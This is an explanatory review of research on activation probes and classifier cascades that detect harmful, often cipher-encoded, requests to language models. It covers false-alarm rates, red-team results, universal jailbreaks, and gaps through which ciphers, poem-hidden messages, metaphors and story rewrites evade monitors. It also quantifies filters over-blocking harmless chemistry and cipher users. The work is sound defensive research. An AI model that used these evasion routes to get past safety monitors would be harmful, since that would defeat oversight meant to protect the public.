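For example, the rolling attention probe that He and colleagues tested on Llama-3.1-8B had an ordinary AUROC that averaged 95.8% over both biology sets. Even if the probe was perfect on the easier set, its ordinary AUROC on the harder one must have been at least 91.6%. This means that when a harmful conversation from the harder set was compared with a harmless one, the probe scored the harmful one higher more than nine times out of ten. But its log-space AUROC on that set was only 19.6%, which means it caught about a fifth of harmful conversations, on average, at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

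AUROC can also hide large differences between probes. Replacing SWiM with SC-TopK raised AUROC by only 0.8 points, from 97.4% to 98.2%, but raised log-space AUROC by 16.8 points, to 82.2%.

### How little AUROC guarantees

Suppose 1.8% of harmless exchanges score above every harmful exchange, and all the other harmless exchanges score below every harmful one. A randomly chosen harmful exchange then scores below a randomly chosen harmless one 1.8% of the time, so the AUROC is 98.2%. But a threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of harmless exchanges catches no attacks. Another probe with the same AUROC could catch as many as about 99% of attacks at that false-positive rate.

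SC-TopK's AUROCs on the five ciphers were all below 99%, so none of them rules out the bad extreme at an FPR of 1%. That extreme is unlikely, though. A more typical assumption is that the scores of harmful and harmless exchanges follow two bell curves (normal distributions) of equal width. The AUROC then determines the distance d between the two averages, in standard deviations, and d determines the TPR at any FPR:

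$$d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}), \qquad \text{TPR} = \Phi\big(d-\Phi^{-1}(1-\text{FPR})\big)$$

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The table applies the formula to SC-TopK's results.

| Test | AUROC | d | Estimated TPR at 1% FPR | Estimated TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext | 99.9% | 4.37 | 98% | 90% |
| Average of five ciphers, after fine-tuning | 98.3% | 3.00 | 75% | 46% |

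If the assumption holds, the probe would miss more than half of encoded attacks at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with one in ten plaintext attacks. These are rough estimates, and nobody has checked whether scores on ciphers follow bell curves. On plaintext, the log-space AUROC would be about 97% under the same assumption. He and colleagues measured 96.0% on the easier biology set, which is probably the source of the 99.9%.

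Youstra and colleagues do plot detection against the false-positive rate, and the probe beats the other monitors at every rate. An appendix compares three thresholds so that providers can choose one to suit their tolerance for risk. But the false alarms in these plots come from harmless questions to ordinary copies of the model, since the benchmark has no harmless messages in cipher. They describe the probe's false-positive rates only as "low to moderate". So neither study shows how many encoded attacks a probe can catch at a rate of false alarms on encoded text that a service could accept.

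Log-space AUROC is a better guide, but half of it still comes from FPRs above 1%, which many services couldn't accept. Because the TPR can only fall as the threshold gets stricter, log-space AUROC is an upper limit on the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. SC-TopK scored 68.3% on the harder biology set, so at that FPR it caught at most 68.3% of the harmful conversations, and probably far fewer.

### Hits and false alarms in a million exchanges

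Harmful exchanges are rare, so even a low FPR can produce many more false alarms than hits. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and can choose between two thresholds.

| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 1% | 0.05% |
| TPR | 80% | 50% |
| Harmful exchanges caught | 80 | 50 |
| Harmful exchanges missed | 20 | 50 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 500 |
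| Share of flags that are correct | 0.8% | 9.1% |

If π is the share of exchanges that are harmful, the last row is

$$\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

The lenient threshold catches 30 more harmful exchanges but adds about 9,500 false alarms, or more than 300 for each extra catch. This might be acceptable if a flag only leads to a second check. If a flag ends the conversation, thousands of people would lose an answer to a harmless request.

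Sharma and colleagues built an early filter that red-teamers attacked for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works on nearly all harmful questions in a subject. But the filter was far too strict and refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's chat service.

For a later version, the researchers tried many pairs of thresholds for the prompt and response classifiers and chose the pair that caught the most attacks within set limits on false alarms. A pair could raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer WildChat conversations and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of prompts that includes many borderline or harmful-looking requests. Its false positive rate on single-question WildChat conversations could be at most 5%.

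An FPR is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the harmless examples used to measure it. In their work on representation re-use, Cunningham and colleagues included OR-Bench in their harmless test data and warned that it would produce many more false positives than typical conversations do. A threshold that gives an FPR of 1% on their data might give a much lower FPR on ordinary traffic.

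Very low FPRs are also hard to measure. The easier biology set has 11,000 harmless conversations, so an FPR of 0.1% means 11 false alarms, a count compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Cunningham and colleagues chose log-space AUROC partly because they found the TPR at a single FPR too noisy.

### Alarming words in harmless conversations

People who work on subjects related to the harm trigger false alarms more often. In chemistry, He et al. compared 895 harmful examples with several sets of harmless ones. The table gives SC-TopK's log-space AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B for each harmless set.

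| Harmless examples | Log-space AUROC |
|---|---|
| MMLU (school and college science questions) | 99.9% |
| ChemPile (chemistry data from several branches of the subject) | 94.5% |
| WildChat, subjects other than chemistry | 87.6% |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 81.2% |
| Ether0 (chemistry reasoning problems) | 78.3% |
| WildChat, chemistry | 68.0% |
| SMolInstruct (requests to generate molecules) | 62.3% |

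The probe looks almost perfect against exam questions, but much worse against the chemistry questions people ask a chatbot. The SMolInstruct result is less reliable because that set has only 50 examples, so a single false alarm gives an FPR of 2%.

Separate classifiers have the same weakness. Sharma and colleagues' later classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of MMLU's chemistry questions and 26.05% of GPQA's. On 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, they blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that the model refused. The increase on general traffic was only 0.38 percentage points. At 3.4% per question, a chemist who asked 20 questions would have an even chance of at least one unnecessary block, if blocks were independent.

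Larger models seem to help reduce false alarms. When Sharma et al. held robustness constant, larger classifiers generally had fewer false alarms on chemistry questions. He et al. found a similar trend for probes, with SC-TopK's log-space AUROC in chemistry rising from 76.2% on Qwen3-8B to 80.5% on Qwen3-32B. Using a larger model for a probe takes little extra computation, since the service already runs that model to answer users.

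To test how probes respond to dangerous terms in innocent settings, He and colleagues took about 64 terms from Anthropic's rules on biological weapons, including the names of toxins, and combined them with 12 settings such as crossword clues, typing corrections, translations and geography questions. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a prompt for each combination, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how suspicious each prompt looked. The researchers kept only the 448 prompts with the most innocent rating.

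Every probe had a lower AUROC on these prompts than on the main biology tests. A fine-tuned classifier dropped by a similar amount, so the problem isn't limited to probes. SC-TopK beat SWiM by 1.5 points on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen3-8B, and came second on both models. But the researchers report only AUROC for this test, so we can't tell how many of the 448 prompts a probe would flag at a realistic threshold.

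In one example, a novelist asks whether "Neo-Ebola" is too obvious a name for a fictional disease. SWiM flagged this prompt and SC-TopK didn't. The older probes also flagged several harmless discussions of biology that SC-TopK classified correctly.

For these examples, the researchers calculated what share of harmful conversations the probe would miss if the threshold were set at a given token's score. This shows how much detection a developer would give up to avoid a false alarm. If the figure for "Neo-Ebola" were 20%, any threshold high enough to stop flagging the novelist would miss at least 20% of harmful conversations.

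SC-TopK was less successful on questions about *Plague Inc.*, a game in which players try to infect the world with a disease. He et al. report that most of the probes wrongly treated requests for advice on the game as harmful. SC-TopK's design helps when one alarming word appears in an ordinary conversation, but it can't help much when the whole conversation is about spreading a disease, because many parts of the text then look suspicious. He et al. report the same difficulty with long professional conversations full of technical terms.

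### Harmless encoded text

People also have ordinary reasons to give a model encoded text. Programmers paste code and logs that contain Base64. They also paste hashes, which are short file fingerprints that nobody can decode. Other users solve cipher puzzles for fun or take cryptography courses.

These uses could add many false alarms even if they are rare. Suppose 0.2% of harmless exchanges contain encoded text and a monitor flags every one that does. That would add about 2,000 false alarms per million exchanges, four times the total for the strict threshold in the earlier example. If the share were 0.05%, the monitor could flag every harmless encoded exchange, making it useless to anyone who works with encoded text, and still have an overall FPR below 0.1%.

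A threshold set on plaintext may also be wrong for encoded text. A cipher that lowers every score can make a probe miss attacks, and one that raises every score can make it flag harmless messages. Neither shift changes the AUROC on encoded messages.

Neither He and colleagues nor Youstra and colleagues report a false-positive rate on harmless encoded text. The false-alarm tests that Sharma and colleagues describe used ordinary chats, chemistry conversations, exam questions and OR-Bench. So these studies don't show how often a monitor would block someone debugging a Base64 string or solving a cipher.

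### Flagging the encoding itself

Some monitors flag encoding on purpose. Sharma and colleagues instructed their prompt classifier to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, "regardless of the actual content of the cipher or encryption". They also told it to flag any conversation too obfuscated to understand, so that Anthropic could investigate. Another baseline classifier, which judged responses, had instructions to flag every response in cipher.

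The training data for Anthropic's early probes followed a similar rule. Cunningham and colleagues generated the examples from a written list of permitted and restricted content, which listed teaching the model novel ciphers as restricted. A probe trained on such examples could learn to score encoded text highly regardless of its meaning.

However, the researchers also rewrote training examples in ciphers, and they don't say they rewrote only the harmful ones. If they rewrote some harmless examples and kept the harmless label, the probe was also trained on encoded text labeled harmless. This might have trained it to distinguish a user who teaches the model a new code from one who uses an existing code. Cunningham and colleagues don't report testing this.

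There is a good case for using the policy in a separate classifier. The classifier may be unable to decode the message, and missing a request for help with a biological weapon could be far worse than refusing a puzzle. A rule about ciphers in general also covers ciphers that attackers haven't invented yet. It can also stop an attack after the user has explained the code but before they ask for anything dangerous.

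The policy can also catch attacks that don't begin as ciphers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes attacks that scatter a harmful question through a long text, for example as fragments in the functions of a computer program, and have the model reassemble it. These attacks often became detectable once the model began to answer, because the reassembled text resembled the ciphers that the classifiers had learned to block.

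The rule affects few users, but it can affect them severely. Taken literally, it applies to a student who explains a Caesar cipher and asks the model to use it, a novelist who teaches the model an invented language, and a linguist who describes a language the model doesn't know. Some users could repeat their question in plain English, but the student couldn't practise the cipher that way.

The rule also works poorly against well-hidden messages, as Claude Sonnet's misses on the poem ciphers suggest. Because it relies on appearance, it would flag a programmer's harmless Base64 string more readily than a harmful message hidden in a poem.

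A probe has less need to treat the encoding itself as harmful, because it can use the guarded model's own decoding. A rule against teaching new ciphers might still be worthwhile for a system that guards against weapons, because the probe could miss a message that the model only partly decodes. But a developer could apply that rule separately and train the probe only on whether the content is harmful, which would make the false alarms from each easier to count.

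Training the probe this way would require harmless encoded examples. Sharma and colleagues have some evidence that better harmless data can improve detection as well as reduce false alarms. When they added synthetic examples based on a list of harmless topics, robustness improved by over 40%. They had already included a large pool of ordinary harmless text, so the gain came from examples chosen to show what the classifier should allow. They think the classifier probably got better at recognising the kinds of harmless questions used to set its thresholds, which would let it use lower thresholds within the same limits on false alarms. The published list includes cybersecurity and blockchain technology but has no entry for ciphers or encoded data.

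## Probes in a cascade with separate classifiers

A lenient threshold does less damage if a flag only leads to a second check. In a cascade, a monitor that uses little compute scores every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. Anthropic tested probes as the first monitor in 2025, in Cunningham and colleagues' work on representation re-use.

The researchers varied their training prompts with jailbreak templates, other languages and ciphers. They tested on roughly 6,500 harmful prompts. About 4,000 were dangerous biology questions altered in similar ways, some of which were missing from the training data. The other 2,500 came from red-teamers who had used them to get harmful answers. The researchers ran the monitors only on prompts, which make up most of the tokens a service processes.

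For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned four smaller models as separate classifiers. These cost about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much to run as the guarded model.

| Monitor | Assumed cost, as a share of the guarded model's | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, mean of all tokens | 0.1% | below the 0.6% classifier |
| Probe, exponential moving average (EMA) | 0.1% | between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
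| Suffix probe | 3% | between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | about equal to the 25% classifier |

The compute figures for the EMA probe, the mean probe and the retrained layer are illustrative. The comparison may also be a little unfair to the separate classifiers, because the researchers trained each one on data in proportion to its size, and they note that small models would improve with much more.

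They don't report results for encoded prompts separately, so a probe that matched the 2% classifier overall could have done much better or much worse than it on ciphers.

### The cost of a second stage

If the first stage costs C₁ per exchange and the second costs C₂, the cascade costs

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

where f is the share of harmless exchanges that the first stage passes on. Harmful exchanges are too rare to affect the total much. Suppose a probe costs 0.1% of the guarded model's computation, the second stage costs 100%, and the probe escalates 5% of traffic. The cascade then costs 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.1%. Nearly all of this is the second stage, so escalating half as much traffic would cut the cost almost in half, to 2.6%.

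Cunningham and colleagues used a second stage of this size, a fully fine-tuned version of their largest model. Putting either the EMA probe or the retrained layer in front of it cut compute by a factor of more than ten with no significant loss in performance. The retrained layer was generally the better first stage, but the EMA probe did better when the whole cascade's compute had to stay below 5%. This is because, by the formula, a 5% limit lets the probe escalate 4.9% of harmless traffic, while the retrained layer uses most of the compute itself and can escalate only 0.75%.

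In this design, the system treats anything the first stage doesn't escalate as harmless, so a harmful prompt that gets a low score from the probe never reaches the stronger model. The researchers therefore warn that good results on a fixed test set may not hold up against people who attack the first stage directly. The prompts they used came from red-teamers who had attacked Claude 3.5 models without knowing about these monitors.

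### Judging a response together with its prompt

Constitutional Classifiers++ (Cunningham et al., released in January 2026 and published at ICLR) covers responses as well as prompts. The researchers built and attacked four systems, and only the last uses a probe.

The first was their version of Anthropic's previous design, with one classifier for the prompt and another for the response. The second used a single exchange classifier, which evaluated the prompt alone and then evaluated the response as the model wrote it, together with the prompt. It could therefore detect a harmful answer even if the user had told the model to call certain reagents "food flavorings".

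This required no new training method. Cunningham and colleagues found that their ordinary prompt classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. Serving it cost 50% more than the previous design because a larger model now had to read the responses.

An exchange classifier has the key to a code only if the user put it in the prompt, and even then the classifier must apply it. This is easy with a rule such as "call the reagents flavorings" but harder with a table of 26 letter substitutions, particularly for a small model. If the attacker taught the guarded model the code by fine-tuning, the conversation may not contain the key.

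The third system saved money by using two exchange classifiers in a cascade. The first stage, a model about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5, checked all traffic and escalated about 10% of it to the second stage, a fine-tuned Haiku 4.5. If running Haiku on all traffic costs 1, this cascade costs about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that.

### The probe as first stage

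The fourth system replaces the small first-stage model with a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model being guarded. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. Compute drops about eightfold, from 0.43 to 0.055 in the same units as before, which matches the reduction Cunningham and colleagues report.

The final system is about 40 times cheaper to run than the single exchange classifier. The probe accounts for only part of this saving. The earlier cascade had already cut costs 5.4-fold, and the researchers attribute a threefold reduction to the updated Haiku classifier alone. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a public summary of the work, estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

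For an escalated exchange, the final score combines the logits of both stages:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The second stage therefore adds to the probe's evidence without replacing it. A response that the probe flags can still continue if the classifier's logit is low enough.

The researchers ran the system in a shadow deployment, where a system normally scores traffic without acting on the scores. It ran on real Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 and flagged 0.05% of queries. In a million queries, the probe would escalate about 55,000 and the combined score would flag about 500 of those, so more than 99% of escalated queries would go through.

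The table shows the results for all four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets useful answers to more than five of eight target questions about weapons. An answer counts as useful if it has at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

| System | Uses a probe? | Computation, relative to the previous design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Queries refused in real traffic |
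|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design | no | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | no | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | no | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | yes | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic compares the 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for its original classifiers and calls it an 87% drop. But the researchers' own version of the previous design had a rate of only 0.073%, and both exchange-classifier systems without a probe refused less than the system with one. The systems ran in different periods and guarded different models, so these small differences may not mean much. Still, the results provide no evidence that the probe reduced refusals, and its clear benefit was that the system needed less compute.

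Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the probe system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak that got detailed enough answers to all eight questions. They found four universal jailbreaks for the previous design and one for the exchange classifier. Participants in the bounty program found none for the cascade of two classifiers, but expert red-teamers outside the program did, using automated tools and substantial effort. Cunningham and colleagues don't describe a similar outside effort against the probe system.

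One vulnerability is too few to rank the systems with confidence. If the probe system had been as vulnerable per attempt as the previous design, red-teamers would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. Assuming attempts were independent, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time, or nearly half the time at the exchange classifier's rate. Between the second and third systems, the researchers also replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with grading rubrics. These changes improved the submissions, so they probably made the later tests harder.

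There is therefore good evidence that the probe greatly reduced the compute the system needed without making it noticeably weaker, but only suggestive evidence that the probe made it stronger. The researchers also don't say how many attempts used ciphers.

Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was also deploying probes to detect cyberattack requests in real time, along with new ways to block malicious traffic.

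### Two thresholds in the Gemini cascade

Kramár and colleagues built a cascade for cyberattack prompts in which the probe can classify a prompt by itself. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and as harmful if it is above an upper one. A second model reads only the prompts that score between the two. The best second model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, with written instructions and no fine-tuning.

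On an error measure that gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic, Flash alone scored 2.04% and the selected probe scored 2.64%. The cascade had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. Because the probe's own cost is negligible, this implies that the cascade sent only about 2% of the traffic to Flash. The error was lowest when the cascade sent about 8%, and it rose when the cascade sent more.

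Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is more expensive than Flash, was a worse second stage at every level of cost, even though the researchers favored Pro by ignoring the cost of its reasoning. Most of the error bars overlap, however, so the ranking of the cascades is uncertain. The study reports no separate results for encoded prompts.

### Do probes and classifiers make different mistakes?

A cascade is most useful when the classifier doesn't repeat the probe's errors. Suppose a probe escalates 98% of attacks and 5% of harmless exchanges to a classifier that, alone, would flag 90% of attacks and 1% of harmless exchanges. If their errors are independent, the cascade catches 88% of attacks and flags only 0.05% of harmless exchanges. The developer could then lower the classifier's threshold and catch more attacks than the classifier could alone at the same false positive rate. If the probe instead escalated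 every harmless exchange that the classifier would flag, the cascade's false positive rate would stay at 1%.

In their work on representation re-use, Cunningham and colleagues found that some cascades did slightly better than their strongest classifier, even though the first stage was weaker and didn't contribute to the final score. They think this happened because the classifiers' errors were uncorrelated, so a lenient first stage would remove many more false alarms than real attacks.

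The tests in Constitutional Classifiers++ are more direct. Cunningham and colleagues ranked about 7,000 red-team exchanges by the scores of a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and of two separate classifiers, Haiku 4.5 and the smaller first-stage model. The probe's ranking agreed less with Haiku's than the smaller classifier's did. Low agreement alone would not make the probe useful, since random scores would also agree little with Haiku's. But averaging the probe's logits with Haiku's let through far fewer attacks than either did alone, at a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Averaging the two separate classifiers helped much less.

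The researchers chose the weight for each pair on the test set, which slightly favors the combinations. This advantage probably doesn't explain the result, since combining the probe and Haiku with equal weights worked almost as well.

It's less clear that the difference comes from reading activations. The probe uses a larger model than either classifier, so the difference may come from that model's greater knowledge. Combining Haiku with a text classifier fine-tuned from Sonnet 4 would help separate these explanations. If that pair did just as well, it would suggest that model size matters more than the method.

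The Gemini results also show different strengths. The table gives the share of attacks that Kramár and colleagues' selected probe and Flash missed.

| Type of attack | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Published jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that gradually become malicious | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Requests rewritten as part of a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |

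Flash seems better at attacks that require following a story or a long conversation, while the probe was better at jailbreaks that add something to a request or hide it in code. A stricter threshold for one of them couldn't produce this pattern, because the stricter monitor would miss fewer attacks of every type.

The Constitutional Classifiers++ probe caught nearly as many attacks as Haiku, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. A cascade suits this kind of probe because a scientist's flagged question can go to the second stage instead of being refused.

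None of these comparisons isolates encoded text, where mistakes are especially likely to differ because only the probe can use the guarded model's decoding.

### Encoded text between the stages

Neither Anthropic's nor Google's researchers report how their cascades handle encoded messages, but readers can infer some of this from how the stages combine their scores.

A probe can catch more attacks as the first stage of a cascade than by itself, because its threshold can be more lenient. The probe tested by He and colleagues had an average AUROC of 98.3% on ciphers that the guarded model had learned. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that escalates 5.5% of harmless exchanges would also escalate about 92% of these encoded attacks. If the probe had to refuse exchanges by itself, at an FPR of 0.05%, it would catch fewer than 40%. For ciphers the model hadn't learned,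 the first stage would escalate only 12% of attacks under the same assumption. It would miss the rest, but a model that can't decode a request can't help much with it.

When a probe escalates encoded prompts to a separate classifier, that classifier is the weak point. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, neither Llama Guard 3 nor WildGuard blocked more than two of 100 harmful prompts in any genuine cipher. If a classifier like these made the final decision, the cascade would block about two encoded attacks in 100, even though the probe had escalated 92.

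Anthropic's second stage should do better than this because Haiku 4.5 is a much more capable model, but it could still miss some ciphered messages. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Opus 4.5 decoded four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic's cascade guarded, may also be able to decode messages that Haiku can't.

The combined score offers some protection. If the system flags exchanges with a final score above T, the probe's logit has to satisfy

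$$z_{\text{probe}} > \frac{T-0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}}{0.55}$$

The table uses invented logits with T set to 0.

| Exchange | Probe | Classifier | Combined score | Classifier's verdict alone | Combined verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded attack, classifier mildly reassured | 4 | −3 | 0.85 | harmless | harmful |
| Encoded attack, classifier strongly reassured | 4 | −6 | −0.50 | harmless | harmless |
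| Harmless code, classifier mildly suspicious | −1 | 1 | −0.10 | harmful | harmless |
| Harmless code, classifier very suspicious | −1 | 4 | 1.25 | harmful | harmful |

The probe can therefore outweigh a classifier that can't decode the message, but only if the classifier's logit isn't too negative. A classifier that gave every encoded exchange the same logit would preserve the probe's ranking and only move the threshold. At a constant −3, the probe would need a logit above 2.45, and at −6 it would need one above 4.91.

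If the classifier's logits on encoded text varied at random, they would also add noise. If they varied independently and as widely as the probe's logits do within each class, the AUROC for encoded messages would fall from 98.3% to about 95%.

Each stage's influence depends on the scale of its logits as well as its weight, which is 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. If the probe's logits usually lay between −3 and 3 and the classifier's between −10 and 10, the probe would usually move the total by at most 1.65 and the classifier by at most 4.5. The classifier would then outweigh the probe in most disagreements, despite its smaller weight. Cunningham and colleagues publish neither the scales nor the final threshold. We therefore know that the probe still counts after escalation, but not whether it can catch an encoded attack that the classifier would allow.

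Because Anthropic trains its classifiers to block some uses of ciphers, the second-stage text classifier may also make the opposite mistake and give a high score to anything that looks like code, even if it is harmless. It could still clear a poem that the probe had correctly escalated, since Youstra and colleagues' Claude Sonnet monitor often missed messages hidden in poems.

The Gemini design instead treats a probe score above the upper threshold as final. Youstra and colleagues suggest a similar rule, with immediate rejection for the highest scores and further checks for a middle range. Under such a rule, a second model that can't read the encoding can't clear an attack that scores above the upper threshold. But encoding may lower the probe's score enough to put the attack in the middle range, where the second model's classification is final. Harmless messages with very high scores also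 get no second check.

Another option is to make the second stage better at decoding. It could be a large model because it handles so little traffic. With 5.5% of traffic escalated, a second stage that uses as much compute per message as the guarded model would bring the total to about 5.6% of the guarded model's compute, compared with about 1.5% for one that uses a quarter as much. Alternatively, the system could decode the message before the classifier reads it. Zhang and colleagues report that a system called DecipherGuard does this and fixes much of the weakness that encoded prompts expose.

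Neither remedy works well if a customer has fine-tuned the guarded model on a private cipher. A larger classifier wouldn't know the cipher. Only the customer's own copy of the model could translate the message, and the customer could train it to translate badly. Even without such training, the copies in Youstra and colleagues' tests missed more harmful prompts in the poem ciphers than the probe on their activations did. For private ciphers, a cascade should probably still flag a prompt with a high probe score when the second stage finds nothing wrong.

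## What the published tests leave unmeasured

If a customer has taught the guarded model a private cipher, a provider may have to rely mainly on the probe. Almost all the published evidence for relying on the probe comes from one situation, in which a fine-tuned model reads a ciphered prompt.

### Answers written in cipher

The table shows what the probe read in each of the main studies.

| Study | Guarded model | What the probe read | Separate results for ciphers? |
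|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B in the cipher test | conversations with the user's turns in cipher | yes |
| Youstra and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B | the last token of a ciphered prompt | yes |
| *Trojan-Speak* | models of several sizes | ciphered inputs | yes |
| Cunningham and colleagues, representation re-use | Claude 3 Sonnet models | prompts | no |
| Cunningham and colleagues, Constitutional Classifiers++ | Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | prompts, and responses as the model wrote them | no |
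| Kramár and colleagues | Gemini | prompts | no |

Only the Constitutional Classifiers++ probe clearly read activations while a model was writing its answer. Some of the 7,000 red-team exchanges in its test probably contained encoded answers, because attackers had used disguised output against the earlier system. But Cunningham and colleagues give a single success rate for all attacks, so the probe could have missed most of the encoded answers without changing that rate much.

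Youstra and colleagues do not make clear whether their probe scored completions or only prompts. Their main text mentions collecting activations for each "prompt (and completion)", but their step-by-step procedure lists only prompts. Even if some scores covered completions, the probe read only the last token, so it would have judged an answer only after the model had finished it.

The published tests already produced most of the material needed to test a probe on a model's output. To confirm that each attack worked, they included a check in which the cipher-tuned copies answered harmful questions in cipher. The answers were then decoded and graded with StrongREJECT, an automated measure of how useful a jailbreak's answer is. Running a probe over the same answers, token by token, would have shown whether it detects harm in text that the model is encoding.

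A model's ciphered output could be harder or easier to monitor than ciphered input. The model presumably keeps track of the word it is spelling, but much of its computation at each token may go into choosing the next letter or number. A probe trained on plaintext has also had no training on activations like these.

A careless test could also overstate how well the probe works. The activations during an answer contain information from the prompt, so a probe might give the answer a high score only because the question was harmful. Researchers could check for this by comparing the probe's scores on two ciphered answers to the same harmful question, one that helps and one that refuses. A probe that responded only to the question would give both about the same score.

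### Encodings the model already knows

In all three studies with separate cipher results, the high scores came after the model had learned the cipher through fine-tuning. He et al. chose ciphers they considered rare in ordinary training text, so the model would have to learn them. Most users can't fine-tune a model this way, but anyone can paste a Base64 message into a chat. An ordinary chat service will therefore more often face encodings the model learned in its original training.

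None of these studies reports how well a probe on a chat model detects harmful requests in Base64, or in any other encoding that the model can already read. Cunningham and colleagues included ciphers among the alterations to their training prompts but reported only combined results. Constitutional Classifiers++ mentions Base64 as a way to disguise output but gives no detection rate for it. Youstra and colleagues left for future work the encodings that users introduce without fine-tuning. Developers may still have such figures in system cards or internal tests.

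The closest results come from Zhang and colleagues, who tested 19 encodings without cipher fine-tuning. But their probes read the activations of safety classifiers, and the classifiers' base models couldn't restate most of the encoded text. Probes on a chat model that decodes Base64 well could give very different results.

A probe may do well on a familiar encoding such as Base64, because a probe trained on English lost very little accuracy in other languages and a model may treat the encoding somewhat like another language. The main doubt is that safety training rarely covers Base64, so any part of the signal that reflects an upcoming refusal may be missing. But the ciphers in the fine-tuning experiments were also outside the model's safety training, and the probes still ranked harmful messages well.

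For standard encodings, a provider also has the simple alternative of decoding the message before a text filter reads it. *DecipherGuard* (2025) describes a system that decodes Base64 with an ordinary software library. For a Caesar cipher, it tries all 25 possible shifts and keeps the version that a language-detection program rates as most like English. A random substitution cipher has 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible tables, which is too many to try, although letter frequencies can help to solve a long message.

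A probe is most valuable for encodings that no standard tool can decode. Standard tools can decode Base64, so comparing a probe with a text classifier that reads the decoded text would be more useful than comparing it with one that reads the Base64 itself.

### Larger and newer models

He et al. tested probes on models with up to 32 billion parameters, but ran the cipher experiment only on Llama-3.1-8B. Youstra et al. used the 70B version. Meta released both models in 2024. In *Trojan-Speak*, probes did about equally well after cipher training at every model size tested, so size doesn't seem to matter much for ranking ciphered messages within that range.

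It's less clear whether these results apply to the frontier models of 2026. Anthropic and Google have built probes for Claude and Gemini, which are much more capable than the models in these tests, but neither company's researchers report results for ciphers.

More capable models can probably use more kinds of encoding. The 70B model couldn't use even a simple version of RSA, but Youstra and colleagues expect future models to learn increasingly sophisticated ciphers.

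The Llama experiments scored messages as the model read them, so they couldn't test harder ciphers that a model might decode only after reading. Each cipher they used had a direct rule, such as replacing a letter or taking the last word of a line, which a model can learn to apply while reading. RSA requires arithmetic to recover each piece of the message. A newer model might do this arithmetic in written reasoning or by running a short program, so the service would have to run the probe on the reasoning and the program's output too.

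Outside researchers can't read the activations of Claude or Gemini, so only Anthropic and Google can repeat the cipher experiments on those models. Anyone with enough computing power could run them on a recent open model.

### Code words and metaphors

Researchers can check whether a model can decode a ciphered message by asking it for the plaintext. Metaphors are harder to test because no fixed rule links them to their meaning, and a message can be more or less explicit.

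Constitutional Classifiers++ gives the example of a riddle that calls hydrochloric acid "winter's breath" and includes clues about the substances that form it. The model has to solve the riddle from general knowledge and can then answer in the same poetic language. The paper doesn't report how often its probe detected metaphors or code words, although some of the red-team exchanges probably contained them.

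In principle, a probe should have an advantage here because the model has to interpret the riddle. But the activations for "winter's breath" might represent poetry much more strongly than chemistry, particularly if the whole conversation keeps to the metaphor.

Results for other indirect language aren't encouraging. Kramár and colleagues' probe often missed cyberattack requests rewritten as stories, and Ermellino and colleagues' probes did worst on implicit hate speech. But neither test used agreed substitutes for dangerous words, so probes could do better or worse on code words.

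*Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) uses activations to detect concealed jailbreaks, but its examples hide the request in a fictional setting. In one harmless pair, the user asks for advice on protecting creative work from piracy, first as part of a film script and then as a forum post in a documentary drama. Both versions mention the subject in ordinary words, so a probe could detect it without interpreting a metaphor.

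A direct test could keep the coded passage the same and change only the explanation before it, so that the code words stand for dangerous materials in one version and cooking ingredients in the other. Researchers would then compare the probe's scores on the passage. If the scores were the same, the probe would be missing the difference in meaning. If they differed, it would be using information from the explanation, and researchers could vary the explanation to find out how explicit it had to be to affect the scores.

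### Attacks aimed at the probe

Three of the studies used only static tests and acknowledge this as a limitation. In the work on representation re-use, Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes might do worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because a probe is built into the model the attacker is trying to manipulate. But the attacker still needs that model to understand the request well enough to give a useful answer, which may limit how far the activations can change.

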